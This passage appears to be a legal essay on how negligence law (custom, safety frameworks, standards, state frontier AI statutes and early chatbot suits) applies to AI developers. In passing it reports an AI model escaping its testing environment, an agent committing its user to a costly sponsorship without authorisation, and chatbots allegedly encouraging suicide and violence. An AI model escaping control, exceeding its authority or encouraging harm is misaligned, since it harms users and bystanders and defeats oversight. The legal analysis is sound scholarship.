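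Suppose someone uses a company's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and an injured patient argues that the developer should have had outside experts test the model's hacking abilities before releasing it. If all the other frontier developers arrange such tests, the patient has strong evidence that the developer departed from custom. If only one does, there is no clear custom, but the patient can cite *The T.J. Hooper* and argue that the developer should have done the same. If none does, the developer can cite custom in its defense, and the patient has to persuade the court that the whole industry has fallen short of reasonable care.

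The most careful company's practice does not automatically set the standard for everyone else. It shows that a precaution is feasible and, if the practice is public, that competitors could have copied it. But the jury still has to consider whether the precaution was worth its burden. That question was easy in *The T.J. Hooper* because radios were cheap. An AI company, however, might adopt an expensive safeguard because its own model is unusually risky or because it hopes to attract cautious customers.

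The least careful company does not set the standard of care, though it would benefit if the others copied it. They could do so without any agreement, since no company wants to pay for safeguards that its competitors do without. Custom is weaker evidence of reasonable care in frontier AI than in an industry where hundreds of firms have tried different approaches and learned from accidents.

### Published safety frameworks

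Outsiders cannot see most of what frontier developers do. Much of the public evidence comes from their safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to identify and reduce catastrophic risks. Many developers adopted these frameworks voluntarily, though statutes now require some of the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria each. An expert witness could make a similar comparison to show that most of the industry accepts a particular precaution.

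The frameworks have much in common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds that developers commonly plan for internal and external oversight and for periodic updates. But the frameworks differ on important details. For example, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks to assess their models, while most others do not. An undated METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies, including Mistral AI, that had agreed to a set of international safety commitments but had not yet published a framework.

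Custom is what companies actually do, and a framework only describes what a company intends to do, so a plaintiff who relies on competitors' frameworks may need testimony or internal documents to show that those companies follow them. The frameworks also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, beginning in September 2023, with four dated between February and May 2026. Industry practice may change several times between the allegedly careless decision and the trial, but a jury should consider the practice at the time of the decision.

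A developer's own safety framework can be used as evidence against it. Suppose a company states in its framework that it will test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge, but skips the test to meet a release date. If someone then uses the model to make a toxin, the framework is evidence that the company foresaw the risk and considered the test practical. This does not by itself prove negligence, because courts generally do not treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard. Doing so would penalize companies for setting themselves stricter rules than the law requires. A jury may still view a company less favorably for ignoring its own safety policy.

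Deleting the commitment before the release might not protect the company, because the plaintiff could use the earlier version to show that the test was feasible. But courts usually do not let plaintiffs use improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, because that could discourage defendants from making them.

A framework can also help the developer. A developer that followed its framework can argue that it complied with custom if its competitors had similar ones. Records of how it applied the framework may also show that it took the risk seriously. This defense is weaker if the framework is vague or leaves out an obvious precaution, because a developer cannot define reasonable care for itself. But developers have a reason to write vague commitments, because they could be sued over specific ones. This adds to Ramakrishnan's concern that tort liability discourages developers from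 disclosing risks.

### Proposals for a professional standard

A professional standard would give custom much more weight, because the jury would decide only whether a developer departed from accepted practice and could not reject the practice itself. Choi considers whether people who build AI models meet the three conditions for applying this standard. They partly meet the first, because they often choose training settings by trial and error without a good theory of why they work. They would meet it less clearly if experts agreed on standard methods, as Choi thinks they may. The second is easier to meet, because a model only approximates the world and will sometimes be wrong.

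Choi doubts that AI meets the third condition. In 2024 Choi compared AI services to early air travel, which was promising but not yet essential, and for which the first Restatement recommended strict liability. *AI Malpractice* therefore favors strict liability in the near term, and a reviewer in Jotwell, an online law journal, agrees. After that, Choi would apply the professional standard only to work that still depends on disputed judgments, and ordinary reasonable care to the rest. The comparison with early aviation is less convincing than in 2024 because AI is now more widely used, although widespread use does not make a service essential.

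Choi was more favorable to a professional standard in the essay *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, published later that year. Choi suggests this standard is arguably a better fit than ordinary reasonable care while practices are changing quickly, because it allows different approaches. Developers would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices, and experts would have to explain the industry's customs in court.

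Sharma (2025) proposes a more ambitious reform in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*. Engineers would need a license, preferably from a federal board that includes members of the public, to build commercial AI products. The profession would write detailed technical and ethical standards and discipline engineers who violated them. In return, courts would judge engineers by professional custom. Sharma expects this to help engineers resist pressure from their employers, since they could refuse an order that would amount to malpractice.

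Sharma's proposal would also clarify who is responsible. In 1981, walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 114 people. One engineer argued that a colleague was responsible for the faulty part, but a professional committee decided that the engineer whose seal approved the final design was responsible for all of it. Sharma suggests holding whoever gives final approval to an engineering decision for an AI product responsible in the same way.

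The most obvious obstacle to holding AI engineers to a professional standard of care is that they are not licensed. Sharma thinks courts will refuse to apply that standard until they are. Choi thinks a license is neither necessary nor sufficient, but courts following Choi's reasoning would also wait, in their case until AI services became essential.

The lack of settled practice is a harder problem. Sharma replies that medicine is uncertain too, since doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, but professional standards can still rule out the worst conduct. This is a reasonable answer for well-understood mistakes, such as training a medical model on plainly unsuitable data, but it is less helpful when developers disagree about how to test a new and dangerous capability. Peters observes that medical experts often do not know how many of their colleagues follow a practice.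 Experts on frontier AI would also find that much of the relevant practice is confidential. Because there are so few companies, a developer might also present its own approach as a respectable minority view, and a jury would have almost nothing independent to compare it with.

Licensing could also miss some of the most important decisions. Executives may decide when to release a model, and Sharma would not necessarily require licenses for research that does not produce systems for the public. Work on the OpenAI model that escaped its testing environment in July 2026 might therefore not have required a license.

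Treating AI developers as professionals would help plaintiffs in some ways. Choi notes that the usual limits on recovering purely financial losses do not apply to malpractice claims, so a customer defrauded by a carelessly built sales agent might have a better case. Professionals also cannot use a contract to avoid malpractice liability. But a legislature could give plaintiffs these advantages without letting developers' customs define reasonable care. It could instead adopt something like the newer medical test, which defines reasonable care by what other experts regard as competent. Academics and former employees could then testify that a practice was incompetent even if every frontier developer followed it.

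## Written standards and statutes as evidence of care

Custom is hard to prove when most of an industry's practice is confidential, and a written standard is easier to show a jury. Technical standards are agreed ways of doing something. Many are written by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and most are voluntary. Courts generally treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care and leave the final judgment to the jury. A statute can have a stronger effect, because breaking one sometimes proves carelessness by itself. California, New York and Illinois have recently passed statutes about frontier developers.

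### How a standard reaches the jury

In the earlier example, a patient sues a developer after someone uses its model to shut down a hospital's computers. Suppose a voluntary standard recommends testing a model's hacking abilities before release, and the developer skipped the test. The patient's lawyer would normally hire an expert, such as a security engineer, to explain what the standard recommends, why it applies to this developer and how the developer departed from it. The developer can hire its own expert to argue that the standard covers other kinds of systems, or that its own tests were just as good.

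The judge usually decides before trial whether the jury will hear this evidence. Federal judges must check that an expert has used a reliable method and applied it properly to the facts, and many state judges do something similar. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes a New Jersey case in which the judge excluded an expert who had listed the relevant standards in his report but never applied them. Courts are more flexible when no standard covers the product. In *Jaycox v. Terex*, a federal court in Missouri let an expert rely on "equivalent" standards and left the jury to decide how much weight they deserved. Hurwitz and Lu expect this to happen often with AI, with lawyers arguing over whether a general cybersecurity or software standard is close enough.

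The standard must also apply to the defendant. In *Almonte v. Averna Vision & Robotics*, an expert relied partly on federal workplace safety rules to criticize a machine's manufacturer. The judge excluded that part of the opinion because those rules bind employers, but allowed the part that relied on mechanical engineering standards. An AI developer could similarly object to a standard on how hospitals should deploy AI safely.

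Judges can exclude even relevant evidence if it is too likely to mislead the jury. In *Whyte v. Stanley Works*, the defendant wanted to use a standard about hammers to show that the plaintiff had misused one. An Ohio appeals court rejected this because jurors might have thought the standard was legally binding on the user.

If the standard is admitted, the judge tells the jury how to use it. In a 2022 Georgia case, *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance*, a federal judge allowed jurors to consider ISO standards as "one of the factors" but would not tell them that violating a standard is automatically a breach. In the hospital case, jurors would likewise learn that the developer skipped a recommended test, but they would still have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have run it.

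### What the survey of 107 cases found

Hurwitz and Lu surveyed how courts treat standards in practice. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for terms such as "industry standard" near "liability", and read the results to find decisions that discussed standards in substance. This left 107 cases, about products and activities such as ladders, bicycle helmets, forklifts and power lines. They summarized each case and outlined their findings, then used ChatGPT to look for further patterns in this material and to draft the two parts of the article that report the survey and apply it to AI. They describe their prompts and say that the draft was then revised by hand.

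They conclude that compliance with a standard is "almost never conclusive" and that noncompliance is "rarely sufficient by itself". More depends on what a party is trying to prove with the standard, whether the standard applies to the defendant and the risk, when it was published, and whether an expert has used it properly.

They give the size of the sample but not how many defendants complied with a standard or how many of those won, so "almost never" describes their reading of the cases, not a measured rate. They acknowledge that the sample is neither comprehensive nor large enough for detailed statistical analysis. It also leaves out unreported decisions, and their search terms could have missed cases where a standard was so clearly decisive that nobody argued about it. The citations also need checking, because one footnote merges a Pennsylvania case and a New York case into one that does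 not exist. The main finding is still believable because it matches what the Restatement and *The T.J. Hooper* say about custom.

There are exceptions, since some statutes give compliance a legal effect and federal law occasionally displaces state tort claims altogether. Compliance also seems to help defendants more against punitive damages. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), for example, a federal judge kept a punitive damages claim from going to trial because the forklift met the relevant standards.

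Whether a defendant can use its compliance with a standard as evidence also depends on the type of claim. In 2023 Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Sullivan v. Werner* that a manufacturer facing a strict liability claim for defective design could not introduce evidence that its product met industry standards, reasoning that such evidence would distract jurors from the product itself. California's highest court allows it for limited purposes, such as showing whether a safer design was feasible. If courts decide that chatbots are products, a developer facing a strict liability claim in Pennsylvania might be unable to tell the jury that it followed a safety standard, though it could in a negligence case.

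### How one standard can help either side

The legal scholar Gary Marchant has argued that technical standards should partly protect autonomous vehicle makers from liability if they follow them and help plaintiffs if they ignore them, according to a review in Jotwell. In the hospital case, either side could cite the standard. If the developer ran the recommended test, it would cite the standard as evidence of care, and the patient would answer that the standard was only a minimum and that such a capable model needed more. If the developer skipped the test, the patient would cite the standard, and the developer would reply that it was voluntary or out of date.

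Both Tesla and plaintiffs suing it have used SAE J3016 in court. This engineering society standard classifies driving automation into levels but does not prescribe any safety measure. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a wrongful-death case in Florida, Tesla wanted to use the standard to show that its driver-assistance system was only "level 2", so the driver had to supervise the car at all times. The plaintiffs objected that this would be unfairly prejudicial, but the judge allowed it. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. In a separate case about Tesla's marketing, the same levels helped customers argue that the name "Full Self-Driving" promised more than the cars could do.

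The date of a standard limits what it can prove. In *Fillingane v. Siemens*, Mississippi's highest court held that a standard published in 1975 did not by itself show what the industry knew in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack*, a federal appeals court allowed an expert to cite a later standard as evidence that a safer design had been feasible. Suppose the hospital attack happened in 2026 and a standard recommending the test appeared in 2027. The patient could cite the standard to argue that the test was possible in 2026, but would need other evidence that a reasonable developer would have known to run it.

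New standards are also less persuasive because they are based on less experience. Railroads had many accidents before their trade association wrote standards for brakes and couplers, and Congress later put similar requirements into law. AI standards are appearing before companies have agreed on good practice or seen many accidents. Hurwitz and Lu reasonably conclude that courts are unlikely to let these standards define reasonable care any time soon.

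### When breaking a statute proves carelessness

Legislatures sometimes decide in advance what people must do to be careful. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court can then treat a violation as a breach, without asking the jury whether the defendant acted reasonably. Section 14 of the Restatement volume on physical and emotional harm sets three conditions:

- The defendant violated the statute without an excuse.
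- The statute was designed to protect against the type of accident that the violation caused.
- The victim belongs to the class of people the statute was designed to protect.

In the classic case, *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving at night without the lights required by statute was negligence in itself. A plaintiff who proves such a violation must still prove causation and injury.

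The same court later recognized an excuse in *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939). Two people were walking along a highway on the side that a statute prohibited, because traffic was much heavier on the other side. The court held that they were not necessarily negligent, since obeying the statute would have put them in more danger.

A statute can also be too loosely connected to the injury to help show negligence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient said that an unlicensed practitioner had injured her and argued that practicing without a license was evidence of negligence. New York's highest court disagreed, because the lack of a license did not show that the treatment itself was careless.

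Obeying a statute has a weaker effect than violating one. Under Section 16 of the same Restatement volume, compliance is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still find that a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. Legislatures often set only minimum requirements, and they cannot anticipate every danger. But a defendant is not negligent for omitting a precaution that would have been illegal.

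### The three frontier AI laws

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force as of early December 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* explains. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which takes effect the same day as New York's law, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028.

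The laws all place most of their duties on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Illinois also delays the framework requirement until 2028.

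None of the three laws gives injured people a clear right to sue over a violation. New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) both state that they create no private right of action. In both states, only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California also leaves civil penalties to its attorney general. According to WSGR Data Advisor, California's law, SB 53, does not expressly bar private suits, but it specifically authorizes them only for employees who suffer retaliation for reporting safety concerns.

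Victims can still bring an ordinary negligence case. The New York and Illinois laws both provide that they do not limit rights or remedies under existing law. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

The legislatures seem to have thought that safety required more than disclosure. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, and New York adopted almost the same words. A plaintiff could quote this finding to a judge, but it doesn't identify any precaution a developer must take.

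### Could a violation be negligence per se?

The bar on private suits does not settle this question. In a negligence per se case, the plaintiff brings an existing common-law claim and uses the statute only to show what care required. A developer would reply that this is still a private suit to enforce the statute, and could cite *Melerine v. Avondale Shipyards* (1981), in which a federal appeals court treated violations of federal workplace safety rules as, at most, evidence of negligence. The plaintiff would point to the clause that preserves existing remedies. Either argument could succeed, but the developer's is probably weaker in California, where SB 53 does not expressly bar private suits.

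A larger obstacle is that these laws mainly concern catastrophes. New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Florida pastor who says that ChatGPT's medical advice delayed his treatment would get little help from such a law. The same might be true of the hospital patient, because a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack that a human hacker directs step by step would probably fall outside the definition.

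Suppose a developer skips the test for dangerous biological knowledge that its framework promises, and someone then uses the model to make a weapon that injures 60 people. A company's internal rules are usually only evidence of what care requires, but New York and Illinois can both penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. The weapon is one of the dangers these laws list and the victims are members of the public, so this is about as strong a case for negligence per se as the laws allow.

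Even here, a court might hesitate to apply negligence per se. Courts defer to safety statutes largely because a legislature has already decided which precaution is necessary. This legislature left that decision to each developer, so a competitor that had never promised the test could skip it without breaking the law. Applying negligence per se would punish the company that made the more careful promise. I expect many judges would treat the violation as strong evidence of negligence and leave the decision to the jury.

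The answer is less clear if the weapon injures only ten people. The plaintiffs could argue that the same test guards against both small and large attacks, so their injuries are the type the legislature meant to prevent. The developer would answer that the legislature deliberately set the threshold at 50 people.

Failures to publish or file documents are much weaker grounds for a claim. They resemble the missing license in *Brown v. Shyne*, because they rarely cause an injury. Failure to report an incident could support a stronger claim. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report certain incidents, including a loss of control that injures even one person. If a developer conceals such an incident and the model later injures someone else, the second victim could argue that a prompt report would have led the authorities to step in, though it might be hard to prove that they would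 have acted in time.

How much a violation proves also depends on the state. New York's courts follow *Martin v. Herzog*, under which an unexcused violation of a safety statute is negligence in itself. In California, a qualifying violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. Illinois courts treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence that the defendant can rebut, so SB 315 is unlikely to support negligence per se in the strict sense.

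### What a clean audit would prove

Under Section 16, a developer that obeys these laws can still be negligent. It could comply fully by publishing a weak framework and following it, and jurors could still decide that a reasonable developer would have promised more.

The yearly audits that Illinois requires will produce useful evidence for both sides. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report on whether the developer substantially complied, where it materially deviated and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

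The auditor checks whether the developer has a framework that covers the required topics and follows it. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough. A clean audit is therefore good evidence that the developer followed its framework, but much weaker evidence that doing so amounted to reasonable care.

A critical audit could be stronger evidence in court. If an auditor reports that a developer has been skipping its biological tests, and an attack follows six months later, the developer can hardly claim it didn't know. The developer must keep the unredacted report while it deploys the model and for five years afterward. Illinois exempts the state's own unredacted copy from public-records requests, but this would not by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the report from the developer in a lawsuit.

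### Do courts already use the NIST framework?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance on how organizations should identify, measure and manage AI risks. Some people claim that courts already use the framework to define the standard of care for AI developers.

The available evidence does not show that courts use the NIST framework to define a developer's duty of care. Hurwitz and Lu list the framework among several AI standards, write that courts have adopted few of them, and name no ruling that used it for this purpose. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026), by a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, discusses how courts are handling negligence claims about AI without a single federal standard. The version on the firm's website gives the NIST framework no special status and predicts that courts will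 draw on evidence from a mix of sources, including industry practices, expert testimony and voluntary frameworks.

The framework would also be difficult to use as a definition of reasonable care because it describes a process for managing risk and does not specify which tests a frontier model must pass. Two developers could both follow it even if one tested for hacking abilities and the other decided the test was unnecessary. A jury would still have to decide which had been reasonable.

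Records of a developer's NIST process could still be valuable evidence. They could help its defense, much like records of its own safety framework, or help a plaintiff show that the process missed an obvious danger. Hurwitz and Lu give the example of a companion app for young people whose maker had a formal risk process but no plan for users who talk about harming themselves.

State frontier AI laws could give NIST's framework more legal force. New York and Illinois require large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their own safety frameworks. Neither state requires developers to adopt NIST's guidance. But if a developer commits to a specific NIST practice in its safety framework and then ignores it, the state could penalize the developer for breaking that commitment, and an injured person could cite the violation as evidence of negligence.

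## What the first AI cases have tested

Judges have started applying negligence law to AI companies, mostly in suits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, violence or delusions. They have ruled on early requests to dismiss or pause a few of these cases, and a Georgia judge ended a defamation case against OpenAI before trial. As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have decided whether a frontier developer took reasonable care, so most of what the public knows about these injuries comes from plaintiffs' allegations, which the companies can still contest.

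### Duty in Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023, and he later died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that his mental health declined severely soon after he started, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also alleges that a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character encouraged him to take his own life, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In October 2024, she sued the app's maker, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in Florida. Her lawyers at Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, say Google helped develop and finance the chatbot.

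In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused the defendants' request to dismiss the claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. She held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty to reduce the risk of harm or take sufficient safety precautions, and noted that the complaint was "replete with allegations" about what the defendants knew. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions" within it. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

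Because the facts were still unproven, Conway decided only that companies in this position could owe a duty of care. She did not decide which precautions the duty required, whether the defendants had omitted any, or whether an omission caused Setzer's death. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like Garcia's could give plaintiffs false hope, but also says such suits could destroy the AI industry.

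The court will probably never answer those questions in Garcia's case, because Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and other families. JURIST reports that the parties had 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case. Ramakrishnan counts four related cases in the settlement, from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. A settlement does not establish that either company was careless.

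### The remedial black hole

Garcia could rely on the general duty of care because her son died, but that duty mostly doesn't cover purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan calls it a "remedial black hole" when a carelessly developed model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, but the victim has no claim against anyone.

A chatbot could sexually harass a child and cause severe distress but no physical injury. People can usually recover for carelessly inflicted distress only in special situations, such as when they were in physical danger or witnessed a close relative's death. A few relationships also create a duty to avoid causing distress, such as a mortician's relationship with a dead person's family, but selling something to a customer rarely does. In 2011 a New Jersey appeals court held that a restaurant owed no such duty to vegetarians who were distressed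 to learn that it had served them meat.

Conway also dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because the defendants' alleged conduct was not outrageous enough, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). If Setzer had survived with only emotional injuries, his negligence claim would have been much weaker, and the emotional distress claim, which is designed for such injuries, would still have failed.

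The rule for financial losses is similar. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report for a client, and a lender who relied on it lost money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because it had no special relationship with the accountants. Ramakrishnan illustrates how badly this rule fits AI agents by imagining a stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and starts giving investment tips. The trader owes nothing to people who lose money by following the parrot's advice. A developer whose model defrauds strangers is in much the same position under existing law.

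*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes an incident that raises the same problem. A man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The organizers threatened to bar him when he said he couldn't pay, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He might have a contract claim against whoever sold him the agent, but he probably has no negligence claim against the developer of the underlying model, because he lost only money.

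Ramakrishnan thinks courts would go too far if they closed the gap by creating a general duty not to cause distress or financial loss. Such a duty might, for example, let some users sue OpenAI over the grief they felt when it withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025. Ramakrishnan proposes a narrower duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. One argument for this duty is that developers have already promised governments to guard against such behavior. Another is that a developer creates the agent that causes the harm, so it is more closely connected to the harm than someone who merely teaches a future criminal to code.

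The proposal has some precedent. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed fraud victims whose loss was purely financial to sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who defrauded them. But the court emphasized that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behavior that he might commit fraud. The case would therefore help plaintiffs most against a developer whose own tests had shown that a model was deceptive.

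Some pending cases may force courts to consider the gap. In a group of suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, some plaintiffs say that ChatGPT harmed them psychologically. An early motion there described eight cases, only five of which include wrongful death claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced more suits over mental health harms. These plaintiffs may argue that a serious mental illness is more than emotional distress, and a court that agrees could compensate them without creating a new duty.

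### Crimes by users

In a mass shooting, the injuries are physical, but someone other than the developer inflicts them. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI moved to dismiss her suit in September 2026, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion as of early December.

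Tort law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but there are exceptions for certain relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), for example, California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI will presumably deny that it has any such relationship with its users. The plaintiff can reply that she doesn't need an exception because OpenAI helped create the danger. Her reply is much stronger if ChatGPT encouraged the gunman than if it only answered his factual questions.

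OpenAI's argument also depends on how much it knew. In April 2026 an anonymous woman sued the company, saying that her ex-boyfriend had just left a mental health facility and would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. In a temporary order, a San Francisco judge required OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order did not decide whether OpenAI owed her a duty. But a company that had received a specific warning naming the potential victim would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen an attack.

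A defendant that knows about one danger does not necessarily know about another. In August 2025, former tech worker Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT had allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and Soelberg's estate later sued in federal court.

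OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to pause that case while the state cases went ahead. He refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). One reason was that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between suicide and violence against others. The ruling was procedural and did not decide what OpenAI knew or should have done, but it suggests that evidence about suicidal users will not automatically show that OpenAI should have foreseen a murder.

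Plaintiffs are still filing similar suits. In a November 2026 case, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

### Walters and the proof of carelessness

*Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia, has come closest to a decision on breach. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a state trial judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent.

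A publisher is negligent in a defamation case if it takes less care than a reasonable publisher with ordinary professional skill would. Walters offered no evidence of what procedures such a publisher would have followed. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes make things up. The judge rejected this argument because it "would impose a standard of strict liability, not negligence", as quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. The judge also accepted testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company leads the industry in reducing such errors, and noted OpenAI's many warnings to users, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

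Future defendants will probably cite this ruling often, but it leaves many questions open. Leading the industry is good evidence of reasonable care, though under *The T.J. Hooper* an entire industry can be careless. Walters lost on this point because he gave the judge nothing else to compare OpenAI with. A plaintiff whose expert identified a practical safeguard that OpenAI had left out would have a much stronger case. The judge also had no reason to consider what a developer should do when a user talks about suicide.

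That issue is central to *Raine v. OpenAI*. The family of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. More families sued that November. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, blame his mental illness and suicide on ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). The coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. The original twelve cases had grown to 33 by December, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

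The newer complaints identify possible precautions more clearly than Walters did. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His family alleges that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts weeks before his death, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. A lawyer involved in the litigation says that OpenAI deliberately chose emotional intimacy over safety. To prove breach, the families will have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently, even considering the drawbacks of each precaution. Ending a conversation could leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to, and alerting the authorities would mean reporting many users who were never in danger. Training the model not to encourage suicide has fewer obvious drawbacks, so the families' strongest argument may be that OpenAI should have done more of it.

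Schulman does not appear to have ruled on duty or breach yet. The negligence claims could continue even if he accepts OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on December 1, 2026, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

The families may be able to argue that what ChatGPT wrote is itself evidence of carelessness. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passerby. He could not say what the workers had done wrong, but the court ruled that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. American courts call this doctrine *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It allows, but does not require, a jury to find for the plaintiff without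 direct evidence of a careless act.

An older version of res ipsa loquitur requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. This requirement fits chatbots poorly because users write half of the conversation and can download some models to their own computers. Under the American Law Institute's newer version, the accident must be of a type that ordinarily happens because people like the defendant were negligent. That fits chatbots better, but judges must still decide which kinds of model behavior qualify.

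Under Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine, a model might count as malfunctioning if it does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort for a human, or if it violates a clear safety expectation that users or others have. A model that urges a child to commit suicide would meet either test. Under a stronger version of the doctrine, the developer of a malfunctioning model would also have to prove that it had been careful.

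The main practical benefit would be lower costs. Ramakrishnan expects that families with evidence this shocking could usually find proof of carelessness, but that the cost of finding it may push them to accept a low settlement. Expert witnesses are also scarce. Many people who understand frontier models used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to test new models.

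The doctrine's weakness is that even a careful developer's model may sometimes fail badly, as the judge in *Walters* recognized about false statements. How strongly one failure suggests carelessness depends on how many failures reasonable care would prevent. Suppose a careful developer's chatbot encourages suicide in one of every 10 million conversations, and a careless developer's does so in ten of every 10 million. If a juror first thought the defendant equally likely to be careful or careless, then after learning of one failure, the juror should put the chance of carelessness at 10/11, or about 91%.

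If reasonable care prevents only a third of these failures, the careless developer's rate is 1.5 per 10 million, and the chance that the developer was careless is 1.5/2.5, or 60%. That is still more likely than not, but two-thirds of the careless developer's failures would have happened even with reasonable care. The chance that carelessness caused this particular failure is therefore a third of 60%, or 20%.

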